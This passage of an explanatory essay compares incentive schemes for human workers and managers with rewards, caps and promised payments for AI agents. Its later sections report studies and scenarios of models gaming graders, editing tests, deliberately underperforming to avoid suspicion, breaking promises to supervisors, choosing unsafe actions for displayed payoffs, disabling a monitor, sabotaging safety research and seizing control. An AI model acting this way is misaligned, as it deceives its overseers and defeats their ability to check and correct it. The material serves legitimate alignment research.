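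The premium can deter only an agent that still expects to receive it. In the OpenAI cybersecurity test, some agents took part in risky experiments after concluding that they had already failed. Similarly, if an overseer cancels the whole premium after a minor first offence, it can no longer deter the agent for the rest of the task.

### Spreading the premium over time

In a continuing job, the overseer doesn't have to put the whole premium into one payment. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, study workers who can save themselves effort by shirking. An employer catches shirkers at a certain rate and dismisses them. Workers will not shirk if

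q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e

where q is the detection rate, e is the effort saved by shirking, and V_E and V_U are the lifetime values of having the job and of being unemployed. Dividing by q gives the formula for the deterrent premium, except that the worker now stands to lose the future value of the job instead of a single payment. The wage must then satisfy

w ≥ unemployment benefit + e + e(a + b + r)/q

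where a is the rate at which unemployed people find work, b is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, and r is how fast workers discount the future.

Suppose the benefit is 50 a month, effort costs the worker 10 a month, and the monthly rates are q = 0.2, a = 0.17, b = 0.02 and r = 0.01. The worker must stand to lose at least 10/0.2 = 50 if dismissed, and a wage of 70 a month is enough to ensure this. If unemployed workers found jobs much faster, with a = 0.97, the wage would have to be 110. If they could find an equally good job at once, no wage would deter shirking, because they would lose nothing by being dismissed.

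A high b or r also raises the wage, because workers who expect to leave soon or care little about the future have less to lose. An AI agent that cares only about its current task is close to the single-period case, where the full premium has to be at stake in that one task.

Shapiro and Stiglitz assume workers who dislike effort, care about money, don't mind risk and compare their expected lifetime payoffs correctly. Workers caught shirking can't deceive the employer about it, and the employer never dismisses an honest worker for shirking. These workers provide only minimal effort unless they fear losing their jobs, whereas the agent in the multitask model will work without incentive pay. An overseer can't combine the two models and assume that a fixed wage will produce both good work and good conduct, because the argument for each depends on what the particular agent wants.

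A large premium also means that the principal pays more than it needs to pay to hire someone. Olken explains that Becker and Stigler's solution was to sell the job for an entry fee that cancels out the premium, so that the official earns only the market wage overall. In the simple model, the principal could then save on audits by making them very rare and the premium very large. But after collecting a large fee, the principal would be tempted to dismiss officials without cause. The premium deters misbehavior only if the agent trusts that it will keep its pay when it behaves well.

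The formula also assumes that the agent can't change the probability of detection, but it may be able to. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, report robust evidence that corruption responds to incentives, but also that anti-corruption policies often become less effective as officials find other strategies. If the server agent learned to hide its use of the password and the chance of detection fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the premium needed to deter it would rise from 500 to 5,000.

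## How have people responded to flat pay and capped bonuses?

A fixed wage suits an agent that does some work without incentive pay and follows instructions when it has nothing to gain either way. Studies of real workplaces give some idea of how well people fit that description and what they do when a bonus stops rising.

### From hourly wages to piece rates

Until January 1994, Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, paid its installers by the hour. Over the next year and a half, it moved them to a piece rate of about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44% and that profits rose too.

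Part of the increase came from a change in who worked there. An earlier working paper with the same title, Lazear (1996), separates this from the change in individual installers' output, using monthly records for about 3,700 installers. After allowing for the month and year, output across the whole workforce was 36% higher on the piece rate. Compared with their own records on the hourly wage, installers produced 20% more. The rest of the increase came mainly from productive installers being more likely to stay or join. These figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large percentage increases. The exact equivalents are about 43% and 22%, so the conversion probably explains most of the gap between the working paper's 36% and the published 44%.

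The same person did about 18% less work on an hourly wage than on a piece rate. This figure is more relevant to an overseer with a single trained model, since changing the pay scheme won't bring in better applicants.

The installers on hourly pay still fitted an average of 2.7 windows a day. But Lazear points out that firms usually combine an hourly wage with a minimum acceptable output and dismiss people who keep falling below it. Safelite's experience therefore doesn't show what people would do if their pay were unconditional.

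Safelite did not choose at random who switched first, and it had recently changed its management. Herbst's *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2025) avoided such problems with a randomised experiment on online data-entry workers. Herbst offered each worker a choice between a standard piece rate and a randomly set hourly wage. After they had chosen, but before they started, he raised some of the lower hourly wages to the highest rate on offer. He could then compare people who had accepted different offers but worked for the same pay.

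Hourly pay reduced the value of a worker's output by 6.4% of the average. Raising the hourly offer by 10% attracted an additional worker whose productivity was higher by 1.6% of the average, so low fixed wages tended to attract less productive workers. Herbst also cites an experiment with tree planters in British Columbia, where nine men worked under both schemes and planted 20% more on piece rates. Flat pay moderately lowered output in all three jobs, but people kept working.

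Safelite could also protect quality unusually well, because a badly fitted window tends to break soon afterwards and the company knew who had installed it. The installer had to replace it unpaid and buy the new glass before taking on any more paid jobs. This largely removes the problem in the multitask model, where pay for output draws effort away from work that nobody measures. The clean-up agent's mistakes may be harder to trace, because the owner of a deleted file might not look for it for months.

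### Moving earnings to another year

A cap gives people a reason to move output, or the record of it, to a time when it will still earn something. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, looked for this among managers of large American industrial companies. Their bonus funds typically received a percentage of earnings above a lower limit, and some schemes also had an upper limit:

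bonus fund = p × min(U′, max(E − L, 0))

E is reported earnings, L is the lower limit, U′ is the maximum amount of earnings above L that counts, and p is the percentage paid.

Suppose the bonus fund gets 2% of earnings above $100 million, and earnings above $200 million don't count. The managers expect earnings of $150 million next year and can use accounting choices to move up to $30 million between this year and next. The table gives the total bonus fund over both years, in millions of dollars.

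| Earnings this year | No change | $30m moved to next year | $30m moved to this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 230 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

In the last row, $30 million of this year's earnings is above the cap. Moving it to next year adds $0.6 million to the fund, even though the company earns no more in total. In the first row, the managers can't earn a bonus this year, so they do best by moving earnings to next year and reporting an even worse result now. Between the limits, moving earnings doesn't change the total, but the managers may prefer to bring them forward and receive the bonus sooner. If the fund received 2% of all earnings, moving them would never change the total.

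Healy collected 1,527 annual observations from 94 companies, including 447 under bonus schemes with a cap. He examined accruals, the difference between reported earnings and the cash from a company's operations, because managers have some control over them. For example, managers can treat more of the factory's overheads as part of the cost of unsold stock, which raises this year's earnings. The part of accruals that came from changes in stock was positive in 80% of observations when neither limit applied, 69% when earnings were above the cap and 59% when they were below the lower limit. On average, it was worth about 2.5% of the company's assets when neither limit applied, 0.8% above the cap and 1.0% below the lower limit.

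An unexpected rise in demand could produce a similar pattern at the cap without any manipulation, because it reduces inventory and brings in cash. Healy therefore compared capped companies with uncapped ones that had similar cash flows. The capped companies had lower accruals in nine out of ten comparisons where the cap applied. When they were still below their cap, they had higher accruals in nine out of ten, as expected if managers were moving earnings into years when they counted toward bonuses. This is better evidence, though it assumes that the two groups did not differ in other ways that affected accruals.

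Managers did not seem to change their formal accounting methods for the same purpose. Healy suggests that changing methods is more costly than adjusting accruals, since companies rarely switch back and forth from year to year. Accruals are also a more flexible way to move earnings.

*Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (2026) describes the evidence since Healy's study as mixed. Holthausen and colleagues (1995) could not replicate all of his findings, but they did find managers holding earnings down at the cap, so that part of his result is better supported. At the lower limit, Gaver and colleagues (1995) found that managers smoothed earnings instead of making bad years look worse.

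Managers could sometimes raise the cap itself. In 1980, Gulf Oil limited its bonus fund to 10% of the dividends it paid. Once the fund reached that limit, paying another $10 million in dividends would allow up to $1 million more in bonuses. Healy notes that such contracts encourage managers to pay larger dividends. An AI agent would have a similar opportunity if its cap depended on something it could influence, such as its own estimate of how many temporary files the server holds.

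Managers can move earnings between years only if their job continues. An agent with a cap of 100 GB a day that finds 150 GB of temporary files on Monday could similarly leave 50 GB for Tuesday. But when a training algorithm scores each attempt separately, the agent can't save surplus output for the next one. The manipulation Healy describes is therefore more of a concern for promised payments than for capped rewards in training.

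### A sales force without a ceiling

The managers in Healy's study could move earnings on paper, but a salesperson who reaches a ceiling can stop selling. Misra and Nair (2011), in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, studied 87 salespeople at an American contact-lens maker over three years. The firm's pay scheme included quotas and a ceiling on commission. Misra and Nair used the data to model how the salespeople responded, and the firm then adopted a new plan without quotas or ceilings. Revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year, and the salespeople changed their behaviour as the model had predicted.

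A commission with a quota and a ceiling can lead salespeople to delay orders. Suppose a salesperson earns 10% commission on sales between $100,000 and $150,000 in a quarter, and has sold $150,000 when a customer offers a further $20,000 order. The order would earn her nothing now, but it could earn her $2,000 next quarter if she passes the quota again and stays below the ceiling. If the firm raises quotas after good results, she has another reason to delay it.

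The firm removed the quotas and the ceilings together, so the 9% can't be credited to either change alone. Targets can also help. According to *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, quarterly bonuses improve the performance of weaker salespeople by keeping them on track to meet their annual quotas.

The contact-lens maker wanted as many sales as possible, so the lost revenue was a cost of the old scheme. But an overseer who wants exactly 100 GB freed would welcome the same response to a ceiling from an agent.

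### Bigger budgets or a quiet life

The drop in sales at a bonus cap doesn't show whether people stay within their remit when exceeding it earns them no extra pay. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that government officials try to expand their budgets even though their pay isn't tied to output, because a larger budget can bring more staff, status and influence. If he is right, a flat salary removes only one of several reasons for officials to expand their budgets.

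Economists have made similar predictions about company managers, whom they suspect of "empire building", or making the firm larger than its owners want. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) tested this using laws that many American states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws made hostile takeovers harder to finance, so managers had less reason to fear that a buyer would replace them. If they were empire builders, they should have used this freedom to expand their firms.

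The laws applied to companies based on where they were legally registered, which was often not where their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company registered in a state with such a law and the other by a company registered in a state without one. A local recession would affect both factories, but the law would protect only one company's managers. Their data contained more than 220,000 annual factory records from 1976 to 1995.

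After the laws, the proportion of factories that a company closed or sold each year fell by 2.5 percentage points, from about 9%. The rate of building or buying factories fell by 1.9 points, from nearly 7%, although the fall was only 0.8 points in another statistical model. Company size did not change significantly. Production workers' wages rose by about 1% and office workers' by about 4%, while productivity and profitability declined. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the managers mostly wanted a quiet life. Managers could avoid fights with unions by closing fewer factories, and they had less searching for good projects to do if they opened fewer.

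Employment in head offices and other support offices rose by roughly a tenth, which does look like empire building. Managers may have enjoyed having more well-paid staff even as they avoided the work of running new factories. Bertrand and Mullainathan also mention an earlier study of acquisitions, in which investors reacted worst to bids by managers who owned little of their own company. They suggest that studying only companies that make acquisitions selects for empire builders, whereas their own results describe the average manager.

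The study examined a change in the managers' job security, not their pay, so it is only indirect evidence about flat salaries. It is more relevant to the misconduct clause in a fixed payment, because it concerns what people do when they become less likely to lose their jobs. These managers did less of the difficult work, which is a different failure from overstepping.

Other researchers have since questioned whether the laws had much effect. Boards could already adopt a "poison pill", which makes a takeover very expensive for an unwanted buyer, when they needed one. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much* applies newer statistical methods and finds little evidence that the laws consistently changed what companies did. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, show that results can depend heavily on a company's existing defences,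 other state laws and court decisions, but they don't accept that the laws provided no extra protection.

Another problem is that when researchers use the same laws to test enough outcomes, some will appear to change by chance. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues correct for this in *Reusing Natural Experiments* and suggest that many published findings based on these laws are false positives. Their criticism applies more to later studies than to Bertrand and Mullainathan's, which was one of the earlier ones.

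The quiet-life effect, if real, seems to depend on what other pressures managers face. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) found that operating performance fell significantly after antitakeover laws passed, but only in industries with little competition. Managers in competitive industries had the same protection from takeovers, but they could still lose customers to rivals if they let costs rise.

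## Do trained models respond to rewards and payments they are promised?

The installers at Safelite and the managers with capped bonuses wanted money before their pay schemes began. An overseer can't assume that a language model wants its rewards in the same way, even though rewards have shaped much of what it does.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner objected to the argument about reward tampering on the grounds that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants them. Suppose a clean-up agent scores well by checking the age of each file and deleting the old ones. Training makes the agent more likely to check ages and delete old files, but nothing in the algorithm adds the aim of scoring well.

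This training could produce several different agents. One might prefer tidy disks, another might delete old files from habit, and another might work out what the grader checks and do that. If they all free 100 GB on the training tasks, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

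Turner also once argued that an agent's main goals form early in training, before it could know anything about reward. He no longer applies this argument to language models, because they have read about rewards and graders before their reinforcement learning begins. If a model already produces thoughts like "the grader will probably check this", and those thoughts lead to better scores, training can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still expects that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing the task. He doesn't count most reported reward hacking as evidence against this view, because a model can find an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers into its code, without caring about the score.

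Højmark and colleagues take the opposing view that training tends to favour models that track the grader, because doing so earns high scores in almost any environment. Working out what the grader rewards helps a model with both file clean-up and maths problems, while a habit of deleting old files is no help with maths. When the grader has flaws, training favours these models further, because a model that targets the grader's judgement can outscore one that does the job properly. Switching to a perfect grader wouldn't reverse the change, since both models would then earn the same score.

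The strength of this pressure presumably depends on how much reward the strategy adds. If an agent's habits already earn the maximum reward, thinking about the grader takes effort and brings no extra reward. So the disagreement is mostly about what happens in real training runs, and experiments can help settle it.

### When a promise has any effect

Unlike a cap used in training, a promised cap or payment affects only an agent that wants what the overseer promises. Of the three clean-up agents above, only the one that tries to satisfy the grader would change its plans if told that 100 GB earns full marks and 400 GB earns no more. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an incentive, however its designers describe it, has no effect unless the agent considers it when deciding.

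The formula for a deterrent wage can include this. As before, g is what misconduct is worth to the agent, p is the chance of detection and W is the payment it would lose. Let w be how much the agent values each unit of the payment, and c its confidence that the overseer will pay as promised. Honesty is then at least as good as misconduct when

w × c × p × W ≥ g

Suppose g is 30, p is 0.5 and W is 100. An agent that fully trusts the overseer to pay behaves well if w is at least 0.6. If it thinks the overseer is only 50% likely to pay, w must be at least 1.2. If w is zero, no payment is large enough.

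### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Measuring w is hard because a model motivated by the grader's approval and one motivated to do what its developers intend usually behave identically. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the difference. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that was asked by a user for an odd number, noticed data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and gave an even one. They also cite an Anthropic model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

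A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants has problems too, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers hope to see. In one trial, GPT-5.5 submitted code in the user's preferred style because it thought the conflict between grader and user was a test.

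The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. One version dealt with two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a compact form called a comprehension and an explicit loop. It went as follows:

1. The researchers described a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated grader gives higher scores to code with comprehensions, while users prefer loops.
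2. A language model expanded the description into thousands of memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

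The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its solutions and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users' preferences would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. The documents described only what the grader and the users preferred, not how AI models behaved, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

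An earlier version of the method, which taught each copy about only one party, failed when Højmark and colleagues tested it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught the model that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and so used them. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help its users might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users like it too. Putting the two parties in direct conflict rules out this explanation.

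To compare tasks with very different starting rates, the researchers usually convert each rate r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%. Without the conversion, a model that already used comprehensions nearly every time would seem insensitive to the grader just because its rate had little room to rise.

### How the gap grew during training

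Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

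The gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was up against. The gaps in pairings without the grader changed much less. Those gaps should have grown as well if the later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better or become more willing to follow anyone in authority. The increase in the grader's favour was clear, but only on two of the four main sets of tasks. Results on the other two were mixed, and the researchers don't know why.

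Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then can't finish the job without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing no matter what and leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The figures are the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

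| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on another task, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Documents saying that the grader wanted the job finished therefore changed little, while documents saying that the grader wanted honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the leadership in them wanted the job finished. Part of that drop may come simply from how much the documents discuss honesty, since both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started. The rest of the drop is fairly encouraging for the idea of giving an agent full marks for honestly reporting that a task is impossible,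 because a model like this one would respond to such a rule if it believed it. But the same model might break promises again once it decided that nobody was grading for honesty.

### What the gap does and does not measure

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role less thoroughly than the others.

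They also tested two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to reward-hack by editing the tests that graded their code. On the comprehension tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that the gpt-oss model had become more strongly reward-seeking than the Kimi model. The fictional documents didn't mention the hacks that these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a general tendency to satisfy the grader, beyond the specific habit of editing tests.

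The o3 result comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the result does not show how the released o3 or any newer model would behave. Training on millions of words of fiction might also change a model in ways besides the intended belief. The copies didn't always recall the documents while working, and the researchers had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method gave reliable results. A small gap in some other model could therefore mean that it doesn't seek reward, or that the training didn't instill the belief.

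The method also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake. The experiments changed which action the grader preferred, not how much reward it gave, so a model with a gap of 86 points might accept a modest guaranteed score or might take large risks to raise its score from 99 to 100. The next step for anyone proposing a cap would be to teach two copies of a model that their graders reward the same thing, but that only one grader stops adding points at 100 GB.

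### Payoffs on display

Many agents can see a measure of their success as they work, such as an account balance or a sales dashboard. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in a simulated workplace called MoneyWorld, where some models could see a display of their payoff. Those models learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of work they had not trained on. When Che and Wu changed what the display showed, the models changed their actions to follow it. Models trained without the display stayed honest.

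The training contained only ordinary money tasks, none about safety. Yet a model that otherwise always took the safe action stopped doing so when the display showed a payment for an unsafe one, and resumed when the researchers hid the display. Che and Wu found the same pattern in models of several sizes and families.

A visible score does not always corrupt an agent. According to *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the paper and so a much weaker source, the display made no difference in a version of MoneyWorld where the descriptions of the actions already showed which one paid best. All the models learned to choose the lucrative action there, whether the display was visible, hidden or random. The display mattered when the best-paid action changed from one episode to the next and only the display showed which it was. Following the display then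 earned about 14 points, compared with about 4 for the honest action and less than 3 for guessing. If this account is accurate, it supports the idea that models learn to track a source of reward when doing so earns them more than their existing habits would.

The podcast also describes weaknesses in the evidence. The clearest results came from a training method that scored every available action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the action the model takes. With the ordinary method, the models followed the display in about 77% to 83% of new cases outside the safety tests. In one test, the safe action still earned its normal reward, but the display offered about three times as much for an unsafe action, and all three trained models chose the unsafe action. Three models is a very small sample, and each task was a single multiple-choice decision.

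That test is close to the situation a promised cap is meant to improve. If a cap reduced the unsafe action's payment to that of the safe one, a model that chooses by the displayed payments would be indifferent between them, unless its earlier safety training made it prefer the safe one.

### Tips and threats

Models like those in MoneyWorld had learned to pursue a payoff. Users sometimes just promise a model money because they think it will try harder. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested this with five models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked 198 very difficult science questions and 100 engineering questions, repeating each question 25 times under every condition.

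The study compared a plain prompt with eight versions that each added something to it. Two offered a tip for a correct answer, either a thousand dollars or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR, kick a puppy or shut the model down. One only stressed that the question was important to the user's career.

None of these made a meaningful overall difference. Of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each set of questions, 5 were statistically significant on the science questions and 10 on the engineering questions. Chance alone would produce about 2 in each set at the usual threshold. The two Gemini models accounted for 14 of the 15 significant differences. Some of the sharpest drops came from the shutdown threat, because it was written as an email and the models responded to the email instead of answering the question.

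The only notable improvement was Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain of about 10 percentage points on the engineering questions. The prompt that produced it promised a billion dollars, but it also told the model to play an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and whose predecessor had been killed for not checking their work. The money probably didn't cause the gain, because the trillion-dollar tip didn't help as much. The additions changed accuracy on individual questions by up to 36 percentage points in either direction, but Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

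These results measure performance and provide little evidence about whether the models would like to be paid. A person who badly wanted a thousand dollars would still fail a physics question that was too hard for them. A model might also already be answering as well as it can, or might not believe a user's promise to pay it a trillion dollars. In the formula above, c was probably close to zero, so the experiment can't reveal much about w.

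A model may answer more accurately after an offer of money just because careful answers tend to follow text about high stakes, so the improvement wouldn't show that the model wanted the money. A test of preference has to let the model choose whether to give up something else for the payment.

### Two offers to Claude

Alex Mallen, who wrote Redwood Research's proposal to satiate models, suggests a test of what a model wants. Developers look for a payment that the model values about as much as, for example, a 99% chance of the inexpensive thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. They repeat this on a range of real tasks and deliver whatever the model chooses. The model's choices serve as evidence of what it wants, so the developers don't have to rely on its description of its motives. The method doesn't work for a wish that covers all of a model's conversations at once, such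 as having its weights stored permanently, because the developers can't grant that in one trial and refuse it in the next.

Mallen tried a simple version of his proposal twice with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He gave the model a draft of the proposal and asked it to explain the Stamp Act's role in the American Revolution. The model could choose either $50 for a charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

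In the first trial, the model chose the donation but denied having the kind of preferences that the proposal describes. Mallen acknowledges that he set this trial up badly. He was willing to spend at most $50 on the second option, so a 90% chance of it was worth at most $45, and the certain donation was at least as good for almost any purpose. In the transcript, the model picks the Against Malaria Foundation, but Mallen writes that he gave the $55 to GiveDirectly. In the second trial, he raised the limit to $60, which made the gamble worth up to $54, and the model declined both options. It answered the history question fully in both trials.

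Two conversations can't establish much, and the choice of a donation is especially hard to interpret. The model said it picked the charity because doing so seemed helpful and socially useful in the circumstances. A model trained to be helpful might accept any harmless offer that a user seemed keen to make, even if the offer had no effect on its behavior outside the negotiation.

The refusal is ambiguous too. A summary of the model's reasoning in the second trial includes a denial that it was a reward-seeker that secretly wanted a number to go up. Mallen takes this as a sign that the model may have thought it shouldn't want such a thing. The draft it had just read describes these wishes as unintended results of training, which could have encouraged the denial. He adds that a model might hide a preference because it expects developers to trust it less if it reveals one, or because it doubts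 that they will pay.

A better test would leave out the explanation and give the agent a reason to turn the payment down. For example, a clean-up agent could choose between two servers, one of which needs twice as much work but comes with a payment of the agent's choice. If the agent wants the payment, it should take the harder job more often as the payment grows, and less often if the researchers stop paying what they promised. To test whether trust matters, researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach two copies of the agent opposite accounts of whether its developers keep their promises. If both copies still chose the same server, the offer of payment probably didn't decide the choice.

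## Does guaranteeing a model its full score stop it from cheating?

Mallen's two trials with Claude tested one step of his 2026 proposal for Redwood Research. Under the proposal, developers satisfy a model's unintended wants when these are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for a high score, unless they catch the model undermining their control. Developers would gain almost nothing by withholding the score, and doing so would give the model a reason to cheat. Mallen would drop the arrangement if it made the model much less useful or more ambitious.

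Some goals sound easy to satisfy, but developers can't safely satisfy them. For example, a model might aim to have its score change the version of itself that developers deploy, or it might seek reward as a step towards lasting power.

Mallen compares the easily satisfied wants to hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about food, and almost anyone who had to lie or steal to eat would probably do so. But hunger is compatible with being a good person, and most societies try to make sure people can eat without breaking the rules.

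Mallen also compares the model to a dog. A hungry dog works harder for a trainer who controls all its food and can see what it is doing. But hunger makes a dog less likely to obey if it is out of sight or has found a spilled bag of food. He thinks an AI doing safety research that people can't easily check is more like the second dog. On this analogy, satiation is most useful where checking is weakest, and an overseer who can check everything may prefer a hungry agent.

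### How large a guarantee

Mallen's test of what a model wants would also fix the guaranteed payment, S, which the model should value like a 99% chance of its favourite cheap outcome. Call that outcome 1 and the neutral outcome, such as no payment, 0, so that S is worth 0.99. Suppose the model could seize the best outcome with a plan that works with probability q and leaves it with nothing if it fails. As before, c is its confidence that the developers will pay. It does better by cooperating as long as

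q < 0.99 × c

With a guarantee, a model that fully trusts its developers should rebel only if its plan is more than 99% likely to work. If it trusts them only 60%, the threshold falls to about 59%. Without a guarantee, the threshold is the model's expected score from honest work. On coding problems that it can solve honestly only 5% of the time, any cheat with a better than 5% chance of success raises its expected score.

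Mallen would allow a small bonus for good work. In the server example, the overseer might guarantee the agent 99 points and add one more for freeing 100 GB. If there are only 60 GB of temporary files, an honest agent gets 99 points. An agent that takes the other 40 GB from a colleague's files expects 100 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the overseer catches it and cancels all its points. Taking the files raises its expected score only if p is below 1%, compared with 40% under the capped reward.

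This assumes that taking a colleague's files cancels the guarantee. Mallen's condition covers attempts to undermine the developers, so an agent that only edits the disk report might keep its 99 points and gain the last one. He suggests leaving out the bonus when the model's other motives are good enough to get the work done.

### Alex's rewards

Mallen illustrates the proposal with Ajeya Cotra's "Without Specific Countermeasures", an account of how an AI company could lose control of its system. The system, Alex, wants things like reward, approval and continued existence. It sometimes gets around its developers to obtain more of them, for instance by disabling a monitor so that nobody notices flaws in its work. The developers catch some of this and penalise it in training, but they want Alex's work too much to stop using it. The penalties teach Alex to avoid only the misconduct that developers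 could catch. The remaining misconduct gets harder to detect with each round of training, until the developers see none. Alex seizes permanent control once it is confident that it can.

In Mallen's alternative, the developers ask Alex what it wants and check its answers by experiment. They find that it prefers a certain reward of 1 to any gamble with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. Alex doesn't mind if the training updates from its rewards never reach the model in use, so the developers give it a reward of 1 after every task, plus a small bonus for good work. Alex has told them the truth because doing so gets it what it wants, and it now has little to gain from a takeover.

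The alternative depends on favourable assumptions: Alex believes the offer, its main unintended want is easy to satisfy, and the developers have some evidence of this. Mallen admits that such a specific want is unlikely to arise naturally. Even if these assumptions hold, the guarantee only delays the problem, because a sufficiently powerful Alex could push q above any threshold. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen adds that people are unpredictable, so a model with modest wants might still find it more reliable to take control than to depend on them. He also calls satiation "currently quite speculative".

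### Lower effort, doubt and hidden aims

Mallen's early readers disagreed most about whether a satiated model would work less hard. Some saw no reason why it would, while others thought it almost certain. Perhaps the desire for a high score keeps a model trying after its code has failed the tests ten times. Once it has that score, it might give up sooner to save effort.

Mallen replies that developers can measure any loss of effort before adopting the scheme. He also thinks such a loss would be partly reassuring. A model that calculated how to maximize its reward would keep working for the bonus, so one that slackens is probably not calculating enough to take over for the sake of reward. But he notes that a model with hidden aims could also do poor work on purpose once poor work is no longer penalized.

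Developers could try to restore the effort by training the model while it is satiated. Mallen worries that the model would then get used to the payment, as people get used to a higher income. Suppose that losing the payment originally mattered 50 times as much to the model as anything it could gain by a takeover. Training it to strive for the small remaining bonus might make the bonus matter much more. Developers could recalculate S if the model had come to want something else that was easy to provide, but not if nothing they could easily provide satisfied it any longer. They would also have to be honest that they were still training it, which makes the guarantee harder to state.

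Metoyer's grid-world agents suggest another reason to be careful about satisfying a want during training. With only the task reward, 11 of 20 training runs produced an agent that solved the task. When Metoyer added artificial needs and a button that satisfied them, only 1 of 20 did. When each press deducted 0.1 points, every run succeeded. These agents satisfied their needs while still learning the task, so the result is weak evidence about a capable model that developers satiate after it has learned. It does suggest that hunger is an imperfect analogy, since a well-fed person can still learn to cook, but these agents mostly failed to learn anything useful.

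Another objection is that the model may not believe the offer, because its developers can shape its beliefs and may invent situations to test it. Mallen recommends that developers visibly keep every promise, even in experiments. A model that believes the offer may still misjudge its own plan. It might choose sensibly in a lottery with stated odds but overestimate its chance of escaping, and the experiment used to set S would not reveal this.

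The most serious difficulty is that satiating a model's desire for a high score can remove an incentive that was keeping it honest. Suppose a model wants a high score but also has a weaker wish to sabotage safety research. Sabotage is worth 0.1 to it, and the resulting bad work would lower its expected score by 0.3, so under ordinary grading it works honestly. With the guarantee, bad work doesn't lower its score unless the developers recognise it as sabotage. The model would then do better by sabotaging the research if the chance of being recognised is below about 10%.

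Mallen describes an extreme case in which 90% of a model's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious. Satisfying the 90% would leave the ambitious part to drive the model's behaviour, although the model would still have a lot to lose if caught. He accepts that this could sometimes be a decisive reason against satiation, and that it is harder to show that nearly all of a model's unintended motivations are easy to satisfy than to find one that is. He favours satiation mainly for models that are mostly motivated to help and are too weak to take over, but whose desire for high scores makes their safety research sloppy.

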